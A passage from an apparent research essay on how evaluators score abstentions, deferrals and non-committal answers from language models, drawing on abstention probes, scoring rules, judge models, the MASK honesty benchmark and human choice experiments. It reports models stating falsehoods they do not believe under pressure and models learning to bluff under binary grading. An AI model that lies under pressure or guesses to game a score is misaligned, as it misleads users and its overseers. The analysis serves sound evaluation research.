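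The models differed widely in how many of the neutral items they recognised, even when given the original prompt and a rule to read. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 84%, Qwen3.5-4B 53%, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B only 9%.

Another prompt asked only whether the rule had any bearing on the action, and told models not to judge whether the action was acceptable. A rule about punctuality applies equally to a guest who arrives on time and a guest who arrives late, so "does not apply" should be equally common whether the action follows the rule or breaks it. For the two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates of "does not apply" differed by less than a percentage point. For the five small open models, the rate was on average 38 points higher when the action broke the rule.

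These models seem to use "does not apply" partly as a mild "no". If they use the neutral option in an ordinary three-option question the same way, dropping neutral answers would remove disapproval more often than approval and make the models look more permissive than they are. Gemma 4's gap fell from 56 points to 15 when it was asked for a short rationale before answering, although that run also used different software.

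### Probes for missing knowledge

Instead of offering an opt-out, a developer can run a separate test to decide when a model should abstain. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six of these tests, or probes, on multiple-choice questions. One uses the probability the model gave its answer, one uses a confidence score the model reports, and one uses a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The other three prompt the model to check its answer, prompt it to say whether it needs more information, or add "none of the above" to the options. Each probe accepts a question if the model seems able to answer it correctly and rejects it otherwise.

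The researchers then shuffled the answer options, inserted spaces or added typos, none of which should affect what a model knows. Shuffling had the largest effect, lowering the main consistency score to 0.40 for the answer-probability probe on Mistral 7B. The paper's abstract describes such results as agreement of around 40%, but the probe made the same decision before and after shuffling on 75% of the questions.

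The lower number comes from a stricter measure. Let $A_1$ and $R_1$ be the questions that the probe accepts and rejects before the change, and $A_2$ and $R_2$ those it accepts and rejects afterwards. The score is the harmonic mean of two overlaps:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{acc}}=\frac{|A_1\cap A_2|}{|A_1\cup A_2|},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{rej}}=\frac{|R_1\cap R_2|}{|R_1\cup R_2|}$$

The overlap was 0.72 for accepted questions and 0.28 for rejected ones. This implies that the probe accepted about 65% of the questions both times, rejected about 10% both times, and changed its decision on about 25%. The 75% agreement therefore comes mostly from questions it accepted twice. Of the questions it rejected at least once, it rejected fewer than a third both times.

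The gap between the two measures is wider still when abstention is rare. The "none of the above" probe comes closest to an ordinary opt-out, because the model picks the option itself. After shuffling, 93% of its decisions for Mistral 7B were the same, yet the overlap of its rejections was only 0.25. In other words, of all the questions on which the model ever chose "none of the above", it did so both times on a quarter. An evaluator interested in deferral should report that overlap along with the agreement rate. ("None of the above" is an awkward opt-out, though, since it also asserts that every listed answer is wrong.)

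Adding a single worked example to the prompt could change almost all the rejections. When the example was an easy question for which the model needed no further information, Mistral 7B's rejections under the "more information" probe had an overlap of only 0.02 with the original ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model copied the "No" from the example.

Measures of quality can miss this instability. A common one, Abstain F1, combines the share of rejections that were right with the share of true knowledge gaps the probe found. The probe that asks Mistral 7B to check its own answer scored 0.50 with both the original and the altered prompts. But its consistency score under shuffling was only 0.46, so it was about equally good each time while often rejecting different questions.

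Different probes also disagreed with each other on the same prompt. The lowest agreement was 7%, for Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations. One of the pairs with this agreement rate, the confidence score and "none of the above", agreed on 54% of questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Two coin flips would match half the time, so 7% is too low to be noise. Such low agreement can arise when one probe accepts nearly everything that the other rejects, and Zhao and colleagues report very different rejection rates.

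The thresholds are a likely cause of the inconsistency. Some probes turn a confidence score into a decision using a threshold chosen on practice questions, which was sometimes as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. Replacing such extreme values with 0.5 raised the consistency of the confidence-score probe under shuffling on HellaSwag from 0.05 to 0.48. Size alone did not solve the problem, since some probes were less consistent on a 70B Llama model than on the 1B or 3B versions. The tests used open models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

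### What a model gains by abstaining

A sensible threshold for abstaining depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks have no such penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that models optimised for such tests learn to bluff.

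They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. Answering then pays if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0.$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. The penalty is 1 point for $t=0.5$ and 9 points for $t=0.9$. (For $t=0.75$ the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.)

If binary grading leads models to guess rather than abstain, as the argument predicts, it also affects their consistency. A model that never abstains is perfectly consistent about deferral, but it can still contradict itself when uncertain, because it may guess one answer under one wording and a different answer under another. Consistency scores that drop non-committal answers reward deferral rather than guessing.

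Evaluators who state the threshold can also test whether a model abstains consistently. A model that answers a question at $t=0.9$ should also answer it at $t=0.5$, where mistakes are penalized less. If it abstains at 0.5 instead, its decisions conflict, and an evaluator can establish this without knowing the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest a related audit, which compares accuracy and error rates across thresholds, but leave open whether current models would pass.

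The scoring argument requires questions with correct answers, so it applies to moral dilemmas only by analogy. It also describes what an ideal test-taker would do, so how much of real models' guessing comes from benchmark grading has to be measured separately.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared 31 models on multiple-choice benchmarks under several scoring schemes from education research that treat abstention differently. In one of them, negative marking, a model scores zero for abstaining and loses $1/(n-1)$ points for a wrong answer to a question with $n$ options. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with $t=1/n$. With four options, answering raises the model's expected score whenever it is more than 25% confident in its answer, so the scheme discourages only blind guessing.

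That may be why negative marking hardly changed the ranking of the models. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the rankings under negative marking and ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.94. Rephrasing the instructions changed the ranking about as much, with a correlation of 0.93. A scheme in which models eliminate wrong options changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.80.

Command R+ abstained most often on all three question sets. On ARC and on MMLU, six of the ten models that abstained least were GPT models. Most models abstained more on SuperGPQA, the hardest set, which suggests some ability to detect difficulty.

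We can use the published scores to check roughly whether abstaining improved the models' scores. If a model with ordinary accuracy $a$ repeated its answers under negative marking and never abstained, it would score $(4a-1)/3$ on questions with four options. For Command R+ on MMLU, an accuracy of 0.751 gives 0.668, but its actual score was 0.618. By this calculation, 17 of the 31 models scored lower on MMLU than they would have by never abstaining. The comparison is imprecise because the scores come from separate runs with different prompts, and for Llama 3.1 405B a rephrased prompt alone raised accuracy from 0.689 to 0.794. Still, it gives little sign that the models as a group abstained on the right questions.

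### Handing the decision to a person

Abstaining on a test only affects a score, but deferring in a working system gives somebody a task. Suppose a wrong decision costs $L$, a human review costs $H$, and the model is wrong with probability $q$. If it acts, the expected cost is $qL$. If it defers, the cost is $H$, assuming that the person always decides correctly. Deferring is cheaper when

$$qL>H,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{H}{L}.$$

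If a wrong decision about a dog costs the landlord $L=400$ dollars in complaints and repairs, and the manager's time costs $H=20$ dollars, the model should defer whenever its chance of error is above $H/L$, or 5%. If the manager gets a share $e$ of the deferred cases wrong, the threshold rises to $H/L+e$, or 7% with $e=2\%$.

If the manager makes no mistakes, this is equivalent to the confidence threshold from the previous section. The probability of being right, $1-q$, must exceed $t=1-H/L$, which is 95% here. A benchmark could therefore reproduce the landlord's costs by deducting 19 points for each wrong answer.

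Some mixed pairs matter more than others under the same cost model. If a change of wording moves the estimated risk from 4% to 6%, the language model acts on the first wording and defers on the second. As long as the true risk lies in that range, the worse option costs the landlord at most 4 dollars more on average, because acting and deferring cost nearly the same near the threshold. If the true risk is 40%, acting costs 160 dollars on average instead of 20, so an occasional failure to defer is expensive. An evaluator who can estimate $q$ could weight each mixed pair by $|qL-H|$ instead of giving them all the same weight $w$.

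This weighting includes only the landlord's costs. The evaluator can add the tenant's cost of waiting to $H$, but that does not address the earlier complaint about unequal treatment.

Adding deferral as an option also raises a scoring problem. Suppose the landlord's model first has to approve or reject 100 requests, and then gets the same requests with "send to the manager" as a third option. These are invented results:

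| First decision | Then approves | Then rejects | Then sends to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (60) | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejected (40) | 0 | 15 | 25 |

An evaluator who records all three outcomes finds 35 changes, with rejections falling from 40 to 15. An evaluator who records only whether the model approved finds 10 changes and a drop in the approval rate from 60% to 50%, so the new option seems to have made the model slightly stricter. This binary score misses the 25 tenants whose rejection turned into a review, because it counts both outcomes as "not approved".

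Safety tests that sort responses into "complied" and "did not comply" also miss changes from one kind of non-compliance to another. If a model used to refuse a suspicious instruction and now reports it to a supervisor, its score stays the same, even though someone now knows about the instruction. A table that breaks down the new decisions by the old ones, like the one above, shows these changes.

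None of the 35 changes is necessarily an inconsistency, since the model did not have the third option the first time. A consistent model may move a request to the new option, but it should not move one from approval to rejection just because the option exists. Economists call a requirement of this kind the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The invented model meets it, because the table shows no switches between approval and rejection in either direction.

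## Judging whether a free-text answer commits itself

In the last example, the landlord's model picked one of three listed outcomes, so its decisions were easy to count. If it writes a paragraph of advice instead, evaluators have to label the paragraph as approving the request, rejecting it or leaving the matter open. They usually use a judge model for this and check a sample of its labels by hand.

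Mistakes at the line between committed and non-committal weigh more heavily on an inconsistency rate than on a simple count, because each pair gives the judge two chances to err. Suppose the judge puts a reply on the wrong side of the line with probability $\varepsilon$, independently each time. Two replies of the same kind get different labels if the judge errs on exactly one of them, which happens with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. A real mixed pair gets matching labels with the same probability. If a share $D$ of the pairs is really mixed, the evaluator will on average record

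$$D'=D\,[1-2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)]+(1-D)\,2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

If the judge mislabels 5% of answers, a model that never switches between committing and deferring will seem to switch on 9.5% of requests. If the true rate is 10%, the measured rate is 17.6%. Nearly half of the recorded mixed pairs are then false, and about one in ten real mixed pairs is missed.

In practice, the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If the judge always misreads a certain phrase and the model uses that phrase under both wordings, the two mistakes cancel. But if the model expresses the same attitude in two different phrases and the judge classifies them differently, the result is false inconsistency. Paraphrase tests make this more likely because a reworded question often gets a reworded reply.

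### One balanced reply under two rules

Suppose the landlord's model replies: "The no-pets rule protects neighbours with allergies, and the doctor's letter shows a real need. I think the two weigh about the same, and I wouldn't pick one."

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, would count this as taking a position. Timoneda put political questions to six AI systems in 7,500 scripted conversations and randomly varied the political identity that the user revealed. Two judge models then sorted the answers by ownership. An answer takes a position if the system presents a view as its own, even the view that both sides have equal merit. It is a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either, or disclaims any personal view. Another label, "asserts a default", covers answers that state one side as though it were correct.

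Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had models read a dilemma with two courses of action and state a decision in their own words. A judge recorded which course the model chose, or "no clear commitment". Policy refusals went into a separate field. The balanced reply chooses neither course, so it would presumably count as "no clear commitment".

Here is how the two rules would probably sort four invented replies:

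| Reply | Ownership rule | Chosen-course rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I think they weigh about the same, and I wouldn't pick one." | Takes a position | No clear commitment |
| "Neighbours may object and the doctor disagrees with them. I can't take sides." | Refuses | No clear commitment |
| "I'd approve it, though reluctantly." | Takes a position | Approve |
| "The reasonable answer here is to approve." | Asserts a default | Approve |

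If the model says the two sides weigh the same under one wording and declines to take sides under the other, only the ownership rule records a change. If it calls the case balanced once and reluctantly approves the next time, only the chosen-course rule does, though a separate score for the direction of the answer would also pick up the change. Neither judge has made a mistake. Ownership is the sensible test for a study of whether an assistant shares its opinions with some users and withholds them from others. The chosen-course rule suits the landlord's case, because he needs a decision and "about the same" doesn't give him one.

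Timoneda's broad definition of refusal greatly affects the results. Under it, GPT-5.5 refused in 7% of its answers on abortion, and the other five systems refused in 76 to 100%. Most earlier audits of this kind recorded a refusal only when a model explicitly declined to answer, which is rare, so they would have missed many of these refusals.

Refusal rates also varied across user groups. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users, or 35%, and refused 97% of the time with everyone else. Fifty conversations with three answers each should give 150 answers, so 11 are missing, apparently because the study excluded answers on which the judges disagreed. Including those 11 would put the 35% figure between 32% and 39%, depending on how they were coded.

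Timoneda also shows how scoring refusals as moderate answers can shrink measured differences. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), DeepSeek's positions averaged 0.09 for strongly conservative users and 8.21 for strongly liberal ones. If it refused both groups at its overall rate of 76%, scoring each refusal at 5 would change those averages to about 3.8 and 5.8, reducing the gap from about eight points to two.

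Using a single label for all refusals can also hide changes. Google's Gemma refused in all 900 of its answers on abortion, but at first it gave long accounts of both sides, and when the user pressed, it said the question had no objective answer. Coders who separated hedging from declining would have recorded a change. The result also depends on which part of the conversation they code. Before anyone asked Gemma directly, its replies to strongly liberal users had leaned liberal, reaching 7.03 on the same scale.

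### Compromises and answers outside the list

The landlord's model might also write, "Let the dog stay for three months, then ask the neighbours." This answer approves the request for now but rejects it as a permanent arrangement. A judge given the options "approve", "reject" and "no clear commitment" could reasonably choose any of them.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, treat such an answer as a choice. They added a compromise and a "reframed" alternative to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. A compromise had to keep at least one core moral aim of each original option and settle the trade-off by a concrete decision rule. A reframed alternative changed the conflict, for instance by introducing a new moral principle or a stakeholder the original options left out. Both had to be realistic and state an action.

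People chose one of the added alternatives about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. The 15 language models chose human-written alternatives in 41.0% of cases and GPT-5's in 82.0%, but the two sets of alternatives were for different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. An evaluator who coded every answer other than the original two as non-committal would therefore discard a large share of the answers that people and models preferred.

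The study was multiple choice, so nobody had to identify compromises in free text, but its definition of a compromise would help a coder who does. For example, "Let the dog stay for three months" states an action and a rule for what happens next, while "We should respect everyone's needs" sounds balanced but states neither.

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) had to code free-text answers for *D2VBench*, a benchmark of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, each with four possible actions. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a ban on his most toxic products, while his father, his customers and rival dealers all oppose a switch to safer ones. The tested model describes what it would do and why without seeing the actions, and two judge models match its reply to every action that fits.

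Some replies matched none of the four. Hao and colleagues read 100 of these and found that 62% referred the matter to formal channels, such as the police or the courts, while 38% were too general to act on. They interpret these referrals as a way of avoiding risk and outsourcing responsibility.

That may be true of some replies, but calling the police is also an action, and in some dilemmas it is the right one. A reply that recommends it hands the decision to somebody else but still proposes a definite step. It failed to match because the list, which language models had drafted and people had reviewed, didn't include that step. Under Choi and colleagues' definition, proposing a mediator might even count as a reframed alternative, and so as a choice.

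An evaluator who puts all unmatched replies into one category would count "report it to the police" and "act with integrity" as the same answer. Dropping these replies would lose every pair in which the model recommended going to the police both times. The 100 replies all came from the unmatched group, so the 62% applies only to that group and doesn't measure how often models recommend going to the police overall.

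Inconsistency is also harder to measure when a reply can match several actions. Suppose the reply to one wording of a question fits action A, and the reply to another wording fits both A and C. An evaluator who requires identical sets records a change, while one who accepts any overlap does not. The overlap measure that Zhao and colleagues used for rejected questions would give this pair a consistency of one half.

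### Honest, lying or evasive

In an honesty test, the treatment of evasive answers can decide which model comes out ahead. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether a model will state something it doesn't believe when it has a reason to. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The procedure for a typical example has four steps:

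1. The model receives a pressure prompt that gives it an incentive to misstate the fact. In an invented version, it writes a press release for a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty.
2. In separate neutral prompts, the evaluators ask about the same fact three times. If the proposition is a yes/no matter, they add two indirect questions on related details.
3. A judge model extracts from each reply the value it gives to the proposition. "Some people say" counts as no clear answer, while "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a clear one.
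4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief from the neutral prompts. If they match, the model is honest, and if they differ, it has lied. A pressured reply without a clear answer is evasive. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the model has no belief on the matter.

Accuracy is a separate measure that compares the model's belief with the truth. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4% and writes 4% in the press release is honest but inaccurate.

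A lie in this scheme is a contradiction between two committed answers, one with pressure and one without. Evasive answers and missing beliefs leave the comparison without a committed answer on at least one side. Suppose two invented models give these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 45% | 30% |
| Lying | 35% | 20% |
| Evasive or no belief | 20% | 50% |
| One minus share lying | 65% | 80% |
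| Honest, as a share of honest and lying | 56% | 60% |

Model A has the higher share of honest answers, while Model B scores higher on one minus the share of lies. B is also slightly ahead in the last row, which excludes evasive answers. Model B suits someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements, but a reader who needs the poverty rate will get it more often from A.

Ren and colleagues use one minus the share of lies as their honesty score and list the share of honest answers separately. Their results contain a striking case of the reversal:

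| Model | Honest | Lying | Evasive or no belief | One minus share lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |

The last two columns follow from the published rates. Of the 32 models listed, Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest share of both honest answers and lies, so it ranks last on the score based on honest answers and first on the one based on lies. It is a very small model, and only 23.0% of its neutral answers were accurate. Under this definition, a model can't lie about a fact if it has no stable belief about it.

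The choice of score follows from the definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker doesn't believe. Ren and colleagues deliberately leave out deception by omission, so a model that evaded every question would get 100%. But calling the result an honesty score suggests that it measures honesty more broadly.

How these answers are treated also affects a main finding of the paper, that larger models are not more honest. The honesty score fell as training compute rose, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Small models more often lack a consistent belief, so they are less often counted as lying. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases without a belief, the correlation was still negative but weaker. Under a stricter measure, which counts an example as a lie if the model lies in any of ten runs, the correlation disappeared. The evidence that larger models are no more honest is therefore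 stronger than the evidence that they are less honest.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, changed a model's internal activations to make it more honest and report that this raised its MASK scores. One minus the share of lies can rise because the model makes more true statements or because it evades more, so the share of honest answers is needed to tell which happened. The distinction matters more here because the paper's own honesty test counts omission as dishonest, so a model that avoids mentioning its error fails it, while a similar evasion in MASK doesn't count as a lie.

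To check the judge, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand at every step that relied on it. The final results from the hand labels and the judge agreed in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statements had been true, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This second check included only examples labelled honest or lying, so it doesn't test whether the judge correctly separates evasive answers from committed ones.

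Errors in that judgment would matter most in the ten-run version. If the judge mistook 2% of non-lying replies for lies, independently each time, a model that never lied would be counted as lying on $1-0.98^{10}=18\%$ of examples.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Some replies contain both a refusal and an answer: "I have no view on tenancy matters. The reasonable thing is to approve the request." A program that searches for "I have no view" would code this reply as non-committal. Under Timoneda's rule it is an asserted default, so the approval counts as an answer. Li and colleagues' rule for refusals supports the same coding, because it classifies a response by what it provides.

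Position in the text can also settle the conflict. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, train models to write out their reasoning, then a reflection on whether it is reliable, then a final answer, which may be "I don't know". They take the answer only from the final part, where they detect abstention by fixed phrases, and ignore any different answer mentioned in the reflection. The reflection gets one of three labels, "correct", "wrong" or "uncertain", and the training reward treats "uncertain" and "wrong" the same. A missing or ambiguous verdict earns neither reward nor penalty on this measure.

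Judging a response by its final answer works when the reasoning comes first, but it would fail in Elkins and Chun's second audit, where the decision came first and the reasoning sometimes opposed it.

Even the final part of a reply may not make clear whether the model is committing to an answer, as in "I don't know, but probably 42". Suppose a model clearly answers 930 of 1,000 questions, 840 of them correctly, and clearly abstains on 60. The remaining 10 replies both abstain and guess, and 3 of the guesses are right. Coverage is the share of questions answered, selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, and effective accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.

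| Treatment of the 10 replies | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Effective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 94.0% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| Abstentions | 93.0% | 90.3% | 84.0% |
| Dropped | 93.9% | 90.3% | 84.8% |

No figure changes by more than one percentage point. An inconsistency rate can change more, because 1% of replies can belong to as many as 2% of pairs. A change of that size would hardly matter for a model with an inconsistency rate of 30%, but it could account for much of a rate of 4%.

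### Testing the judge

Huang had reason to distrust judges, because a judge that picks from printed labels could have the same biases as the models in the study and pass them on to the results. The study covers 20 moral dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations, and examines why models often give the same reply to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the difference between the two forms was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards the option printed last.

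Huang therefore tested the judge by swapping the order of the options in its prompt, replacing the labels with neutral ones, repeating the judgments, and rerunning the whole set with a judge from another model family. Huang also coded a set of hard cases blind to test the boundary between committal and non-committal answers. The judges could always answer "no clear commitment", so they did not have to assign a position to an unclear reply.

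The two judge families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and they never assigned the same reply to opposite courses. In every disagreement, therefore, at least one judge assigned the reply to neither course. Switching judges could turn two matching verdicts into a mixed pair but not into a contradiction, and it could affect at most 1.4% of pairs.

A measure that used no yes/no question also independently supports the judges' labels. Huang had each model rate both courses on numerical scales in 24 versions, and the median correlation between those ratings and the free-text decisions was 0.87.

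In the political audit, the two judges agreed on 93.9% of labels, so up to 12.2% of pairs could change with the choice of judge. Larsen's two judges agreed on an even smaller share. Agreement on stated decisions was 99%, and the difference is probably due in part to the task. A model asked to decide between two courses of action will usually name one, while an answer to "So should abortion be legal?" may give an opinion, lecture on the issue, or do something in between. Answers that argue for one side but never pick an option, like some that Röttger and colleagues found, are hard for any judge to label. High agreement on stated decisions therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement on open-ended advice.

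Some disagreements between judges don't affect the refusal rate. In Timoneda's audit, the judges agreed least on climate change (88.6%), mostly because they differed over whether stating the scientific consensus was a position or an asserted default. Both labels count as answering, but excluding every disputed answer removes these cases, whereas merging the two labels before comparing the judges would have kept them. The results still held when Timoneda used either judge alone, and a human coder's scores were within one point of the judges' in 78% of a sample of 700.

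### What a coding rule has to state

Another team can reproduce an inconsistency rate measured from prose answers only if the published rule settles the borderline cases in advance. For the landlord's model, the rule might count a reply as "approve" or "reject" if the manager could act on it without asking anything further. A trial period would count as "approve", because the dog moves in. A reply that calls the two sides equal would count as "undecided", whether or not the model presents that as its own view. "Ask the manager" would have a separate code, and coders would write out "ask a court" or any other step missing from the list. If a reply disclaims a view and then recommends something, they would code the recommendation.

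The rule also has to specify what the judge sees. Timoneda's judges saw each answer without the surrounding conversation, and one-word answers needed a scoring adjustment. In a test with negated questions, a judge needs to see the question to tell whether a bare "No" means approval or rejection of the dog. But seeing the question's wording may influence the judge's label, so the evaluator should have a sample judged both with and without the question.

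The other team will also need the judge's exact model version, prompt and temperature, the order of its labels, and the number of times it labelled each reply. They need to know how the evaluators handled replies the judges disagreed on, and whether they merged any categories before or after excluding them. A hand-checked sample is most informative if it includes extra borderline replies and the results are reported separately for each label and each wording. If the judge misses deferrals more often under one wording, its errors will look like an effect of the wording, even when its overall accuracy is high.

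Publishing the replies would let others apply a different rule. The landlord's evaluators may be unable to do that, because the requests contain medical letters. They could still publish the labels for each pair, along with a few dozen invented replies that show where their rule separates committal from non-committal answers.

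## Experiments with people who may decline to choose

Economists and survey researchers had to deal with non-committal answers long before anyone put questions to a language model. An economist who wants to know what people prefer usually offers them a menu of options and records which one they take. In most such experiments people must take something, just as a model must under a forced-choice prompt. In 1957 Luce and Raiffa warned that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". (Choices are intransitive if somebody takes A over B and B over C, but C over A.)

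Outside the laboratory, people often decline. Gerasimou (2026), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, cites doctors who would prescribe a drug when it was the only one available, but prescribed nothing when they had to decide between it and a second drug. A forced choice would have recorded a preference for one of the two. (Economists call declining "deferral", but they mean putting a choice off, not handing it to someone else.)

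### Incomplete preferences and indifference

Suppose a landlord has one empty flat and two applicants, a family that has waited a year for it and a nurse who cared for his mother. He has reason to choose the family out of fairness and the nurse out of gratitude, and he can't tell which reason matters more. His preferences are incomplete if he neither prefers one applicant to the other nor finds them equally good. Let $x\succsim y$ mean "$x$ is at least as good as $y$". He is indifferent if both $x\succsim y$ and $y\succsim x$ hold, and his preferences are incomplete if neither does.

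A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from an inability to decide. The nurse now offers five dollars more a month. If the landlord had been indifferent between her and the family, he would now choose her, because her new offer is better than her old one, which was as good as the family's. If he still can't decide, he wasn't indifferent to begin with.

An incomplete preference can also produce the cycles that Luce and Raiffa described. If the landlord has to choose, he may take the family over the nurse's higher offer, her higher offer over her lower one, and her lower offer over the family. An indifferent landlord might pick the family one day and the nurse the next, but he would have no reason to choose the family over her higher offer.

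Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, describe an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer that works this way. People could commit to a slightly improved lottery, commit to a slightly improved cash sum, or keep the choice between the original lottery and sum open for a week. Danan and Ziegelmeyer inferred incomplete preferences if somebody would rather keep the choice open than accept either improvement. (Such a person may also just have hoped to know more in a week.)

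Detecting indifference requires a different test. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Anyone who picked a whole menu could receive any item on it at random, which is a risk only for people who prefer some items to others. Even so, 71% picked a whole menu at least once, and people took both items from 16% of the two-item menus.

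*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* takes some changed answers as a sign that no clear preference exists, since people may declare different preferences when the same problem is presented differently. Indifference would explain other changes. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times. About a quarter made choices that fit a stable ranking across all 75 decisions, and about half of those people revealed at least one tie.

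Dohmen and Gerasimou quote Davidson and Marschak's 1959 warning that one could excuse every inconsistency as indifference. They therefore accept a tie only if it fits a single ranking of all the lotteries. Anyone excusing a language model's contradictions as indifference would need a similar check.

### Choosing headsets with and without a way out

Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked whether people choose more consistently when they may decline to choose. They ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018, with five headsets that cost about the same but had different features. Participants saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could also select "I'm not choosing now".

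At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each person and asked for a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. In the second experiment everyone started with £8, and a winner lost 50 pence for having declined at that menu or £6 for switching to a different headset. Declining therefore cost a little and changing one's mind cost much more. (The first experiment charged £1 and £4, and let people try the headsets before the final choice.)

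After exclusions, 128 people remained in the forced-choice group and 154 in the opt-out group. About a third of the opt-out group declined at least once, and these people declined on almost half the menus.

The main measure was whether a person ever made a choice reversal, meaning they took headset A from one menu and B from another when both menus contained both headsets. In the forced group 57% made none, compared with 71% of the opt-out group (*p* = 0.018). The gap was 14 points in each experiment, though neither result was significant alone. The researchers also counted the fewest choices they would have to delete to make the rest consistent. The average was 0.88 in the forced group and 0.65 in the opt-out group.

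These figures exclude declined menus, so a person who declines everything can't contradict themselves. Eight people declined all or nearly all menus. Excluding them would lower the 71% only to about 69%, but everyone else who declined also had fewer chances to make a reversal.

To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who choose at random. Almost none avoided reversals when they had to choose from every menu, but 9.8% did when the simulation skipped the menus that real participants had declined. A measure proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten subtracts the simulated share from the share of real participants who avoided reversals. The result is 57.0% for the forced group and 60.9% for the group that could decline, which reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to 4. The article doesn't include a significance test for the remaining gap.

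Random choosers are a crude benchmark, because most participants were close to consistent. In the forced group, participants with any reversals had about two inconsistent choices each, and skipping half the menus would often remove both. By a rough estimate, the share of the forced group with no reversals would have risen from 57% by 4 to 8 points if 35% of its members had skipped half their menus at random. Missing choices therefore probably explain between 30% and 70% of the gap.

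The comparison reverses if declined menus count against a person. In its textbook form, rational choice theory requires a choice from every menu, so each declined menu is a departure from it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also fitted a model of incomplete preferences, in which people choose if they prefer one headset to all the others on the menu, and decline if they don't. One participant, for example, picked headset V over W and Y, picked Z over W and Y, and declined when V and Z were both on offer. The table gives the share of people with perfectly consistent choices under each treatment:

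| Treatment of declined menus | Forced group | Group with opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 57% | 71% |
| Dropped, minus the share of random choosers who would pass | 57% | 61% |
| Counted as departures from rational choice | 57% | 44% |
| Accepted where they fit incomplete preferences | 57% | 54% |

The last row uses whichever of the two models fits each person better. Among people who declined at least once, incomplete preferences gave the better fit for 81% but a perfect fit for only 30%. The 81% is weak evidence for incomplete preferences, since textbook rational choice can't account for any declined menu.

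A questionnaire on indecisiveness supports Luce and Raiffa's explanation more directly. Among the most decisive third of participants, about 70% in each group made no reversals. Among the least decisive third, the share was 47% in the forced group and 78% in the group that could decline. The opt-out seems to have helped people who find choosing hard. However, people who declined had higher indecisiveness scores, so part of this difference may again come from missing choices. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after making their choices, so being forced to choose could have affected their answers.

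Some of the inconsistency came from inexperience. In the forced group, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by 5% with each new menu, while the other group showed no clear improvement. Ignoring everyone's first five decisions reduced the gap from 14 points to 8. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's lottery experiment, the share of people whose choices fit a strict ranking also nearly doubled, to 57.5% by the end, although nobody received feedback. A language model that gets every question in a fresh prompt has no such practice, so the human results may not apply to it.

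The first experiment also needs careful reading because one exclusion rule removed people only from the opt-out group. Some menus offered only one headset, and the researchers removed 58 people who declined even those. That was 39% of the people in the opt-out group who had passed the comprehension quiz. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that the results hold with these people included. The second experiment had no such menus and found the same gap.

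### Other experiments with an opt-out

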